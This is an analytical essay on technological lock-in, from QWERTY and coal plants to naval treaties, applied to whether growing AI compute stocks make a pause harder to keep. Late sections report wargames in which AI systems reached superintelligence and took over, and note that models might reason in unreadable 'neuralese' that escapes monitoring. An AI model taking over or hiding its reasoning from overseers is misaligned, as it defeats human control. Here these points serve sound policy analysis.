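- Technical interrelatedness: a keyboard was useful to an office only if typists knew how to use it.
- Economies of scale: every new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to offices, and every new machine made QWERTY more attractive to learners.
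- Quasi-irreversibility of investment: a typist could not easily unlearn a keyboard. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a keyboard that was supposed to be much faster. David cites wartime experiments by the US Navy in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's design. Their later article *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) describes their search for a Navy study that favored Dvorak. Several major libraries couldn't produce a copy, but they found one with a group that promoted the Dvorak keyboard. In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak became 75% faster, while 18 given more training on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the Navy measured the two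 groups differently. It averaged the QWERTY group's first four tests and its last four, and averaging the first four alone removed almost half of that group's measured improvement. An expert who later tested the keyboards for the government reported that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the Navy experiment himself.

That expert's own test in the 1950s had the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. With further practice, they improved more slowly than a matched group using QWERTY.

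Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis showed that switching from QWERTY would not be worthwhile, but not that QWERTY won on merit. They never answered David's point that typing schools taught QWERTY first. Puffert also cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. So QWERTY may well have won by chance, but the harm was small. Even now that anyone can change a computer's layout for free, few people do. QWERTY, the most famous case of lock-in, is therefore poor evidence that lock-in does serious damage.

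### When is lock-in a mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis extended their criticism to the whole theory in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They accept that past choices affect present ones, which is called path dependence, but think this is usually harmless. In some cases, they argue, people regret a choice only because they later learn something nobody knew when they made it. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people knew of a better option, could have reached it at an acceptable cost, and did not take it. They doubt that this happens often, because anyone who knows of a better technology can usually make money from it. In the example above, a company that owned B could spend 90 on discounts for the first customers and recover the money from later ones.

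This is a strong objection to the idea that markets habitually choose badly, but a much weaker one to the case for caution over AI. That case concerns regret that nobody can foresee, which Liebowitz and Margolis set aside because people did the best they could with what they knew. Their standard leaves out the quasi-option value of waiting. As Puffert notes, David had already argued that path dependence can matter because lock-in happens too early, before people know how good each path is.

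British coal wagons are a better example of costly lock-in than the keyboard. British railways used small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert describes, estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries and other firms owned most of the wagons, and regulation required the railways either to carry them or to pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons disappeared soon after the government nationalised the railways and the mines. Another historian has defended the small wagons as convenient for customers, and Scott did not calculate whether the savings would have justified changing the law earlier.

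The wagons survived mainly because the people who would have gained from replacing them did not own them. Ownership in AI is similarly divided, since most leading developers rent their chips from larger companies. The wagon case suggests that divided ownership can prolong lock-in by decades, and that a government can end it quickly by changing who owns the equipment.

Railway gauges show that a standard can outlast the equipment it was first used for. George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways where he had worked, and more than half of the world's railways now use it. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in service, but the gauge has lasted because track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit what is left. Engineers today would generally prefer a wider gauge but do not think the improvement would justify the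 cost of converting.

AI chips may follow the same pattern as railway gauges, since sites and software built for one set of chips favour similar chips next time. With railways, the gauge itself did little harm, and the larger losses came from having several gauges. Spain has kept a different gauge from France partly because conversion would cost about $5 billion.

Nuclear reactors resemble AI more closely in one respect, because political pressure sped up the choice of design. Puffert summarises work by the economist Robin Cowan on why most reactors use a light-water design. Engineers had developed it for submarines, and during the Cold War the United States wanted to demonstrate peaceful nuclear power quickly. Experience with that design then made it the sensible choice for later reactors. Cowan thinks other designs might have proved better with the same amount of development, but nobody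 can check this because they never received it.

### Systems that gain momentum

In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, the historian Thomas Hughes (1991) describes electric power as a system that includes utility managers, engineering schools, investment banks, regulators and public opinion as well as turbines and high-voltage grids. He uses the term "technological momentum" for what happens when such a system grows large. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that a technology in wide use acquires an inertia that is hard to overcome, partly because engineers and designers have built up specialised knowledge of it.

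AI infrastructure already has most of the sources of lock-in that earlier technologies had. Banks have lent against data centres, utilities have planned around their demand, and engineers have made careers designing them. This kind of lock-in can outlast any one building. If a company scrapped a data centre, its engineers would still know how to build another, and its lenders would still want somewhere to invest.

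Politics can prevail over a technology's momentum, as an example from Hughes's own work shows. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single cheap electricity system with a few large power stations, while London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. British engineers knew how to build larger systems, but laws passed from 1882 onwards protected the authority of local governments, which could not have regulated a network that crossed their boundaries. Londoners paid high prices for electricity as a result, but their experience suggests that local authorities can shape a powerful technology for decades. This makes the local votes against American data centres look more significant.

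*Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting) adds later stages to Hughes's account, in which mature systems change form or shrink. Canals and gas lighting were once large systems, but they declined because railways and electric light replaced them. These cases are of little help to someone who wants less of a technology but has no substitute to offer.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

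In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with regulating new technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people don't know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996).

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have altered how cars worked and where they went, but they could not have predicted the effects of leaded petrol or how much cars would pollute the air. Later generations understood the pollution but found cars very hard to change, because so much else had come to depend on them.

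Collingridge thought that reliable forecasts of a new technology's effects were impossible, so he responded to the dilemma by advising people to choose options they could correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they fix it. When people can't estimate the cost of correction in advance, they should prefer options with low fixed costs, because they will lose less if they abandon them.

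Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists Collingridge's four signs of an inflexible technology: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. The largest AI data centres clearly show the last three signs. They take less time to build than a nuclear plant, although their power supplies may take as long. A company that built many small data centres, each able to do other work, would follow Collingridge's advice more closely but would lose economies of scale.

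Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners expect demand to grow and fear shortages, so they build extra capacity. The extra supply then encourages people to use more energy, which appears to confirm the forecast. Something similar could happen with AI if companies build more capacity than customers want at current prices, then cut prices until customers find uses for it. High utilisation would then be weak evidence that the original forecast was right.

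Croy's main objection is that flexibility costs money, and people can't tell how much of it to buy without the forecasts that Collingridge rejects. In the earlier data-centre example, suppose a more flexible design reduced the loss in the bad case from 300 to 10. It would be worth paying up to 58 extra for that design if the bad case had a probability of 20%, but less than 6 if the probability were 2%. Croy also points out that every decision opens some options as well as closing others, so counting options is pointless unless people have some idea which ones they will want.

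The objection is right about how much to pay for flexibility, but Collingridge's advice is still useful. Some flexibility is cheap enough to be worth having across a wide range of probabilities of harm, and people can often find out its price without forecasting the harm. For example, a builder can quote for a hall that suits several kinds of computer without knowing anything about the dangers of AI. Croy's own proposal, which is more modest than Collingridge's, is that when people know very little, they should pursue a variety of options and make sure that at least some are easy to correct.

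### Fossil fuels and committed emissions

Fossil-fuel equipment is the closest example of global lock-in. In *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000), Gregory Unruh combined the idea of increasing returns with research on large technical systems. Cheap fossil energy encouraged governments to build roads and grids, regulators to protect utilities, and universities to train engineers for those industries. Each of these made fossil fuels even more attractive. Unruh called the result a "techno-institutional complex" and argued that it keeps out cleaner technologies even when they would be better for society.

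Climate researchers have since measured part of this lock-in by estimating how much carbon dioxide existing equipment will emit before it wears out. For each plant,

committed emissions = yearly output × emissions per unit of output × years of life left

A 1,000-megawatt coal plant that runs at half its capacity on average generates about 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year. At 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it emits about 3.9 million tonnes a year. If the plant is ten years old and will run until it is 40, its committed emissions are about 118 million tonnes. If the owner closes it at 25 instead, its committed emissions are half that.

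*Committed Emissions from Existing Energy Infrastructure Jeopardize 1.5 °C Climate Target* (Tong et al., 2019) did this for the world's power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings. It estimated that existing equipment would emit 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that power plants then planned or under construction would add 188 billion. To have a reasonable chance of limiting global warming to 1.5 °C, the world could emit only 420–580 billion tonnes more. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, gave very similar central estimates of 660 billion tonnes from existing fossil-fuel infrastructure and 850 billion including planned infrastructure.

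These estimates assume that owners use their equipment about as heavily as in the past and keep it for a normal lifetime, though nothing physical forces them to. When Tong and colleagues varied the lifetimes and rates of use, the estimate for existing equipment ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes. "Committed" emissions are therefore those that will happen unless somebody closes or changes the plants early.

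Owners sometimes retire equipment early. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal plant in September 2024. A carbon price had made coal unprofitable, and gas and wind were available to replace it. But that last plant had been running for more than 50 years, so owners may also keep equipment longer than the calculation assumes.

The same method would give a much smaller figure for AI chips, because they have short lives, but it applies directly to the power plants that supply data centres. A 1,000-megawatt gas plant that runs 80% of the time and emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour produces about 2.8 million tonnes a year. Over 30 years that comes to 84 million tonnes, of which only 14 million would come from powering the first set of chips, which lasts five years.

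### Four reversals

Austria finished a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf in the 1970s and never switched it on. Bruno Kreisky's government supported the plant but put it to a referendum in November 1978, and 50.5% of voters rejected it, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Some people probably voted against Kreisky rather than the reactor, because he had hinted that he might resign if he lost. Parliament then banned nuclear power.

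The plant had cost about 5 billion schillings to build, and upkeep and closure brought the total to around 14 billion, or roughly €1 billion. Publicly owned utilities had paid for it, so the loss fell on Austrian taxpayers and electricity customers. The utilities later built a coal-fired power station nearby, which used the grid connection intended for the reactor but carried different risks.

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, cost about $6 billion, compared with an early estimate of less than $100 million. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Suffolk County concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely, and Governor Mario Cuomo refused to approve an evacuation plan. The owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, finished the plant by the mid-1980s but ran it only in low-power tests. In 1989 the company agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar. In return,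 the state let the company recover most of its costs through higher electricity bills, which made closure acceptable to the company. Long Islanders, including those who had opposed the plant, paid those higher bills for decades.

Zwentendorf and Shoreham show that democratic governments can abandon a finished plant worth billions. Neither plant had customers yet, but Germany has also closed working reactors. It had 17 at the start of 2011 and took 12 years to close them all, shutting the last three in April 2023. The government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation.

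The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best precedent for rivals giving up equipment together. The United States, Britain and Japan were each building battleships partly because the others were. When the treaty conference opened, the American delegation proposed that the three countries scrap 66 large warships, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. The final treaty spared a few of these ships but kept most of the plan, and France and Italy also accepted limits. The five governments agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with some exceptions. Taxpayers had already spent money on the ships, but scrapping them saved the cost of finishing and running them.

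Half of the 30 ships the Americans offered to scrap were still under construction, and the other half were old. The navies kept most of their best working ships. They also converted a few unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, which mattered more than battleships in the next war. Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan announced in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years later.

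During the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use, and nobody planned to reverse the overbuilding. They laid so much partly because they believed exaggerated forecasts of internet traffic. Engineers were also learning to send much more data through each strand, which added to the surplus. In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that less than 3% of the fibre installed in the United States was in use.

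Investors stopped the construction by refusing to lend more, and shareholders and creditors bore most of the loss. Global Crossing, one of the largest builders, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion in debts. Less than two years later, a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. The cables stayed in the ground, and as traffic grew, new owners and companies such as Google used much of the idle fibre at low cost.

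Optimists about AI often cite the fibre boom because it left behind useful infrastructure, which survived a crash that ruined its owners. But fibre stays usable for decades. If AI chips sat unused for as long as some of that fibre did, they would be nearly worthless by the time demand caught up, although the buildings and power connections would still be useful.

### How closely do these cases resemble AI?

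Three differences matter most when applying these cases to AI. Switching equipment off stops harm that comes from running it, but may be too late to prevent harm from something it has already produced. Equipment that wears out quickly gives people more chances to change course. One country's restraint achieves less if its rivals keep building.

| Case | Source of the harm | Life of the equipment | Did others keep building? |
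|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY keyboards | Slower typing, if any | Years for machines, decades for typists' skills | Yes, and rivals copied the standard |
| British coal wagons | Running them, which wasted money | Decades | Rivalry hardly mattered |
| Fossil-fuel plants | The carbon dioxide they produce, which stays in the air | Often 30–40 years or more | Yes |
| Nuclear plants | Accidents while running, and lasting waste | About 40 years or more | Yes, but closure still made local people safer |
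| Battleships | Their use, or the threat of it | About 20 years | Mostly not, but navies built other ships |
| Unused fibre | Investors' losses | Decades | Not for several years, because funding ran out |
| AI infrastructure | Both running models and producing new ones | About five years for chips, 30 or more for buildings | Yes |

AI is closer to fossil fuels than to nuclear power in where its harm comes from. The Austrians removed nearly all the danger of an accident at Zwentendorf by keeping the plant off. But copied AI models, like past carbon emissions, would outlast the sites that produced them, so the timing of a shutdown matters much more for AI than it did for Zwentendorf. The comparison with carbon is also limited, because each extra tonne does a roughly predictable amount of damage, whereas thousands of AI models might do little harm and a single one a great deal.

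The lifetimes are more encouraging, because AI chips wear out sooner than any of the major equipment in the table. But the railway gauge and Hughes's account of momentum are reasons not to rely on this too much. Standards, sites and professions tend to outlast the equipment, and they make it more likely that worn-out equipment will be replaced.

The nuclear cases are least helpful for understanding rivalry between countries. Austria's decision not to open the Zwentendorf reactor made Austrians safer from an accident there whether or not France built more reactors. A country that closed its AI data centres would remain exposed to models trained in other countries, and might also lose influence over them. The naval treaty is a much closer comparison. Governments could count one another's battleships and see new ones being built, much as they can now find the largest data centres in satellite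 images. They could not agree to freeze naval power as a whole, so they limited the ships that were easiest to count. An agreement on large data centres would have the same weakness if developers could make up the difference with better algorithms or with chips spread over many small sites.

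## Does a larger stock of AI chips make a later pause harder to keep?

The most detailed proposal for an AI agreement between the United States and China relies, like the 1922 naval treaty, on equipment that inspectors can count, in this case AI chips. But it would let the world's stock of chips grow about 10,000-fold in ten years. Critics worry about what would happen to those chips if the agreement broke down.

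### A slowdown in which the chips keep coming

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes this agreement, which it calls Plan A. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. They want to prevent an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would follow if AI systems did AI research. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

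Under the deal, both countries declare their chips and stop training new models while they negotiate. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* sets out the rules under which training then resumes. Companies have to publish their algorithms but keep their model weights secret, and governments can agree to ban a method they consider dangerous. From then on, AI improves mostly because developers use more chips, and much less because they invent better algorithms. The AI Futures Project still expects some new algorithms, and sees it as an advantage that companies will invest less in research that rivals can copy.

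Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, defends this choice in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, on the grounds that governments can monitor a data centre and switch it off, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that most of the danger comes from new kinds of AI, which may break the methods that keep current models under control. Making today's kind of model bigger, or running more copies of it, seems only slightly riskier.

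The other reason is that spare compute lets developers use safer designs that need more of it. People can check the readable reasoning of current models for signs of trouble, but future models may reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that people can't read, because it is more efficient. Suppose that keeping to readable text takes ten times as much compute. Compute grows about fivefold a year in the plan's early years, so developers could make up the difference in less than a year and a half. If nobody added chips, they would have to accept much weaker models or much slower work.

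One objection to a complete halt, raised by Astral Codex Ten, is that arms agreements tend to lapse. The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted about thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two. Plan A therefore aims to make AI safe while the deal holds, by using more capable AI systems, and more chips, to help with the research.

### The "dry tinder" objection

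The research group Forethought supports a slowdown but thinks accumulated compute could make a failed deal more dangerous than no deal. Its *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire at a city's gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings from which to study the fire.

The argument begins with the plan's own growth rates. The world's compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Forethought counts one more year at the higher rate and takes 0.2 for the later years:

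start of 2030 to start of 2033: 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude, or about 126-fold

start of 2033 to 2040: 0.7 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.9 orders of magnitude, or about 79-fold

Both are roughly 100-fold, so compute grows about 10,000-fold in all. Forethought credits the AI Futures Project with the estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, two tenfold increases make it 5² = 25 times as fast, and four make it 5⁴ = 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040, leaving people almost no time to notice a problem and respond.

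Kokotajlo accepts the basic point. He suggests that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, because it would have more compute and better AI to start from.

A country that left the deal could also adopt every banned algorithm at once, because companies publish algorithms before governments decide whether to allow them. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would gain enough compute for an intelligence explosion. Forethought expects this to make the deal less stable, because a government that fears a rival will suddenly break out of the deal has a reason to break out first.

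So a larger stock could do two kinds of harm. It could make a breakdown more likely, and it could make any breakdown worse. The condition for building early given in the section on economic models covers only the first. To include both, let h be the chance that a limit on AI fails after bad news and L the loss if it does, with 0 marking the smaller stock and 1 the larger. Building early is better when

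(1 − p)ΔG > p × (h₁L₁ − h₀L₀)

where p is still the probability of bad news and ΔG the gain from having the equipment ready. With the earlier figures, p is 0.2, ΔG is 10 and L₀ is 300. If the limit has an even chance of failing whatever the stock, building early becomes the worse choice once the larger stock raises the loss above 380. Someone can therefore doubt that chips make governments less willing to keep a deal and still have a reason to limit them.

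### What the fivefold estimate assumes

The estimate treats the speed of AI progress as proportional to compute raised to a fixed power ε:

new speed ÷ old speed = (new compute ÷ old compute)^ε

Since 10^0.7 is about 5, ε is about 0.7. In Cotra's simple model, described earlier, ε is ½ when compute for experiments grows but research labour stays fixed. It would be 1 if AI systems did all the research labour and their number grew with the stock of chips. Since 0.7 lies between these values, it is plausible for a period when AI does much of the research, but nobody has observed such a period.

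The results depend heavily on this number. The table shows how long a year-long explosion would take under three assumptions.

| Effect of ten times as much compute | After 100-fold growth (2033) | After 10,000-fold growth (2040) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress 5 times as fast | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Progress 3.2 times as fast (ε = ½) | 37 days | 4 days |
| Progress twice as fast | 3 months | 23 days |

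The calculation also assumes that the same exponent applies across a 10,000-fold increase, and that no step in the research takes a fixed amount of time. Some steps probably do, because an experiment has to finish before anyone can learn from it. If 5% of the year's work could not be sped up, the explosion would be about 11 times as fast in 2033 instead of 25, and about 19 times as fast in 2040 instead of 625. It would take at least 18 days no matter how many chips existed, and most of the added danger would come from the first hundredfold increase.

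Who owns the chips also matters. Forethought notes that under Plan A the American share of the world's compute falls from 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. An explosion using only American compute would therefore be about 350 times as fast as one in 2030, and one using only Chinese compute almost 1,200 times as fast. Forethought also worries that this shift would leave China much better placed to win a race if the deal collapsed.

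The figure of 600 is therefore much less reliable than the claim behind it. A hundredfold increase in compute would leave people with weeks or a few months instead of a year, unless compute hardly affects the speed of AI research. The objection does assume that an intelligence explosion is possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the whole plan, since they would be sacrificing a lot to prevent something they don't believe in.

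### Why begin with little compute?

Forethought's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Forethought is unsure whether this would be safer, because the hardware route has the advantage of AI reasoning that people can read, and new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Its argument for starting with software is that this keeps open the option of building more hardware later.

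Which route is safer depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as whether inspectors can detect cheating within hours, and whether governments can eliminate secret projects or steer research towards algorithms that are useless without a huge number of chips. People will learn more during the slowdown. If they begin with little compute and then discover that software progress is too dangerous, they can build data centres, although this will take time. Beginning with a lot of compute is harder to reverse, because people who discover that they can't control it will have to destroy data centres and factories on which much of the economy depends. Forethought expects them to refuse, and therefore concludes that they should begin with little compute.

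This argument applies the quasi-option value from earlier sections to a choice between two ways of slowing down. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the hardware route is better than software by 10 units and a 40% chance that it is worse by 10. Choosing hardware now, irreversibly, has an expected value 6 − 4 = 2 units higher than staying with software. Starting with software and switching only if the hardware route proves better might capture just 7 of the 10 units because of the delay, but that is still worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 units. With these numbers, even someone who thinks the hardware route is probably better should start with software. The figures are invented, but at these odds the result holds as long as a late switch captures more than a third of the gain.

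Kokotajlo's remark about algorithms bears on that fraction. If several years of software progress produce a dangerous new kind of AI, governments can add chips afterwards but can't remove the knowledge. A late switch might then capture very little. Barnett also considers better training methods harder to reverse than losing track of chips. Compute and algorithmic knowledge are both easier to add than to remove.

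Forethought's partial answer is that unless a ban on neuralese lasts forever, somebody will eventually have to learn how to make neuralese systems safe, so the hardware route only postpones the danger. This answer is weaker if the delay gives developers much better tools for that work, as Plan A hopes it will.

### How much the objection matters depends on the risk without a deal

Forethought concedes that its objection matters little to people who are very pessimistic. If an ordinary intelligence explosion would have a 99% chance of killing everyone, a faster one could add at most one percentage point to that risk. But if the ordinary path carried a 10% risk, perhaps because a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion altogether, the extra chips could raise the risk far more by removing that shortage.

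The size of the effect also depends on how likely the deal is to fail. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A puts the chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If the chance of failure were the same every year, it would be about 6%. The deal would then have an 18% chance of failing in its first three years and a further 30% chance in the next seven, when the stock of chips would be much larger.

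Suppose the deal has a 50% chance of failing and every failure leads to a race. Extra compute would then add half a percentage point to the total risk if it raised the risk in a race from 99% to 100%, but 20 points if it raised that risk from 10% to 50%. If the risk is 10% without a deal and 5% under a deal that holds, Plan A would be worse than no deal whenever a race after its collapse carried a risk above 15%. These calculations overstate the problem somewhat, because the 48% includes deals that degrade without collapsing.

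People who think AI will probably kill everyone can accept the extra chips fairly calmly, as long as the deal buys time for safety research. Oddly, people who think the danger is moderate have more reason to worry about the chips, although they are usually less interested in a deal.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

The AI Futures Project knew of the problem before it published, and proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a solution. Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily reach them, the Americans in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side would move to seize the other's sites, and the owner would destroy its own chips to avoid losing them. New chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Each side would keep a reserve that matched its position before the deal, so a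 breakdown would return the world to roughly where it started.

If this worked every time, the stock of chips would be harmless. Forethought doubts that it would. Detection might take days, and the intelligence explosion could be over by then. Someone planning to cheat would attack the monitoring equipment first, possibly with the help of millions of expert-level AI systems. The cheater could also copy the new model weights to a safe place before losing the data centres, disable the shutdown codes, or send troops to defend the sites.

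Forethought's greatest doubt is whether any country would order the destruction of a cheating rival's chips, since it would lose its own new data centres in return. The expectation of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here discourage countries from enforcing the deal. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because the destruction would reduce its compute from about half of America's to a tenth. To stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. As the stock of chips grew, governments would have more to lose by destroying it and less time to decide.

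To solve this, Forethought suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a breach. That would make the threat more credible, but people would have to trust AI with an act of war before they had finished making it trustworthy.

Kokotajlo has a good answer on detection. Research data centres would publish live logs of their activity, so rival companies and foreign governments could raise the alarm almost at once. On whether governments would be willing to destroy the chips, he says the cost should be huge, because otherwise countries would threaten each other's chips over ordinary trade disputes. He grants that governments might be "too chicken" to act if they thought a rival's project was probably safe. Even then, he argues, they would have had several years to study the risks, which is better than the present race. This is a reasonable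 argument for choosing Plan A over no deal, but not over a deal with fewer chips, which would provide the same years of study. Kokotajlo says he would be "very happy" with a version that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in algorithms.

Voters in the host countries might also object. Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres put there because Canada is an easy target. Kokotajlo replies that other countries might volunteer in return for money and influence over AI. American towns have recently voted against data centres that were far less objectionable.

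A deal can also fail without anyone cheating. The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises that begin with the two countries interested in something like Plan A. In roughly two of them, governments only restricted the compute that developers could use and learned little about safety, and then a newly elected administration removed the limits. AI systems then progressed very quickly to superintelligence and took over. A few games among experts can't establish how likely this is, but they show why limiting the use of chips may not be enough if the chips still exist. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related criticism that the plan explains in detail how to make compute visible but includes no procedures for deciding what to do about it.

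The two sides disagree less than they appear to in this exchange. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen thinks building more data centres during the deal is wise only if scaling up quickly has large benefits, inspection is reliable and destruction is reliable. If these three conditions were independent and each 80% likely, all three would hold only about half the time.

Larsen's first condition rests mainly on the fear of secret projects. A large, monitored stock makes hidden chips less important. If a country hid 100,000 chips, they would be 0.5% of a world stock of 20 million but 10% of a stock of one million. This is the best argument for building during a slowdown. It is also why the AI Futures Project hesitates over a reader's suggestion to dismantle the chip supply chain, though it thinks that plan might be as good as its own.

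But secret projects and a large stock of chips are unlikely to both be severe dangers, because they depend in opposite ways on how much compute speeds up progress. If ten times as much compute makes progress five times as fast, a project with 1% of the world's compute would be 25 times slower than one using all of it. Secret projects would then be fairly weak, but a large stock would be very dangerous if the pause broke down. If tenfold compute only doubles the speed, the secret project would be just four times slower, but the larger stock would also do less harm. So people who think compute speeds up progress a lot have more reason to fear the extra chips and less need of them to stay ahead of secret projects.

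### Hardware overhang as an argument against pausing

People used the same concern to argue against a pause of any kind before anyone applied it to Plan A. If developers stopped improving AI while factories kept making chips, developers would have far more compute when they restarted. They could then train much larger models immediately, and several years of progress might happen in months. The accumulated compute is called a hardware overhang.

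Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023. He thought it safer to develop powerful AI early, partly because there would be less spare compute and so progress would be more gradual. OpenAI then sought far more compute, and by September 2025 it had a $300 billion contract with the software company Oracle. Fortune (2025) reports the contract, along with a sceptic's view that Oracle could not build the data centres in time.

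The two positions can be consistent, although critics see a contradiction. If developers use chips as soon as they arrive, no overhang builds up, and capability may rise steadily instead of jumping. But the building programme weakens Altman's argument in another way. After an early start, a world that had kept its stock of chips small could pause later with little risk of a sudden restart. Building as fast as possible removes that advantage, because any later pause begins with a huge stock and an industry equipped to enlarge it.

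### Would chips keep accumulating during a pause?

The overhang argument assumes that companies would keep buying chips they could not use to develop better AI. Some critics reply that a pause would remove much of the reason to buy them. Investors pay for data centres partly because they expect future models to be far more valuable than today's. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI notes that uncertainty about returns already keeps investment far below what some economic models recommend. A thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, so a wrong guess would be ruinous. A pause would make returns even more uncertain.

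But companies could still earn money from existing models during a pause on training, so chip purchases might fall without stopping. The size of the drop matters less than one might expect. The table continues the earlier example, in which the computing power of new chips doubled every year before the pause and every chip lasts five years. The last column uses the fivefold estimate and counts only the effect of compute.

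| Purchases of compute during a three-year pause | Stock at the end, compared with the start | Speed of progress on restarting, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Keep doubling every year | 8 times | 4.3 times |
| Stay at the last year's level | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Fall by half at once, then stay level | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Stop completely | 0.8 times | 0.8 times |

Purchases would have to fall by about 85% to keep the stock from growing over the three years. Spending would have to fall even further if newer chips offered more computing power per dollar. Unlike a ban on new chips, which would leave no overhang, a pause that only discouraged investors would therefore probably leave some, though much less than the usual argument assumes.

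Even with an overhang, a jump at the end of a pause would not normally take AI beyond the level it would have reached without the pause. The pause would still have delayed that level and given people time to prepare. The harm comes from having to cope with several years of change at once. This harm could outweigh the benefit of the delay if people learn about AI mainly by using each new generation of models, as in Gans's model, but that is much less likely if they can do useful safety research on the old ones.

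### Looking for precedents

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts examined technologies whose progress stalled and later resumed. If overhangs are common, such technologies should improve unusually fast after the break until they return to their old trend. Heninger found no clear example of this.

This is evidence against the idea that a jump is inevitable, but it isn't strong evidence about AI. Most technologies improve through many small changes in design and manufacturing, which stop when development stops. AI has a single general input, chips, which other people keep producing, and developers already know how to use more of them to make better models. The optical fibre left idle after the telecoms boom is a better comparison in that respect, and it caused no sudden leap in traffic. But the fibre was useful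 only once customers wanted to send more data, while an AI developer could use spare chips in a training run immediately.

OpenAI may be a small example within AI. If gw is right, its acceleration in 2026 came partly from idle compute. But no pause was involved, and OpenAI also changed its training methods, so the episode can't show how large the effect of spare compute would be.

Work from 2025 gives more general reasons to expect compute to matter. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* attributes much of the progress in AI to general methods that let developers use more compute to train and run models. Epoch AI expected compute and investment to keep growing exponentially until 2030. In its article on lead times, it argued that larger data centres take longer to plan and build, which would slow the growth of compute and therefore AI progress. By late 2026 the slowdown had not yet shown up in the largest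 American companies' capital spending.

Compute and capability are correlated, but better algorithms have often arrived at the same time as more chips. Their effects may also be hard to separate, because some algorithms help much more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Switching to the transformer was worth as much as having six times the compute when training used about 10¹⁵ calculations, and 28 times the compute when training used 100 times more.

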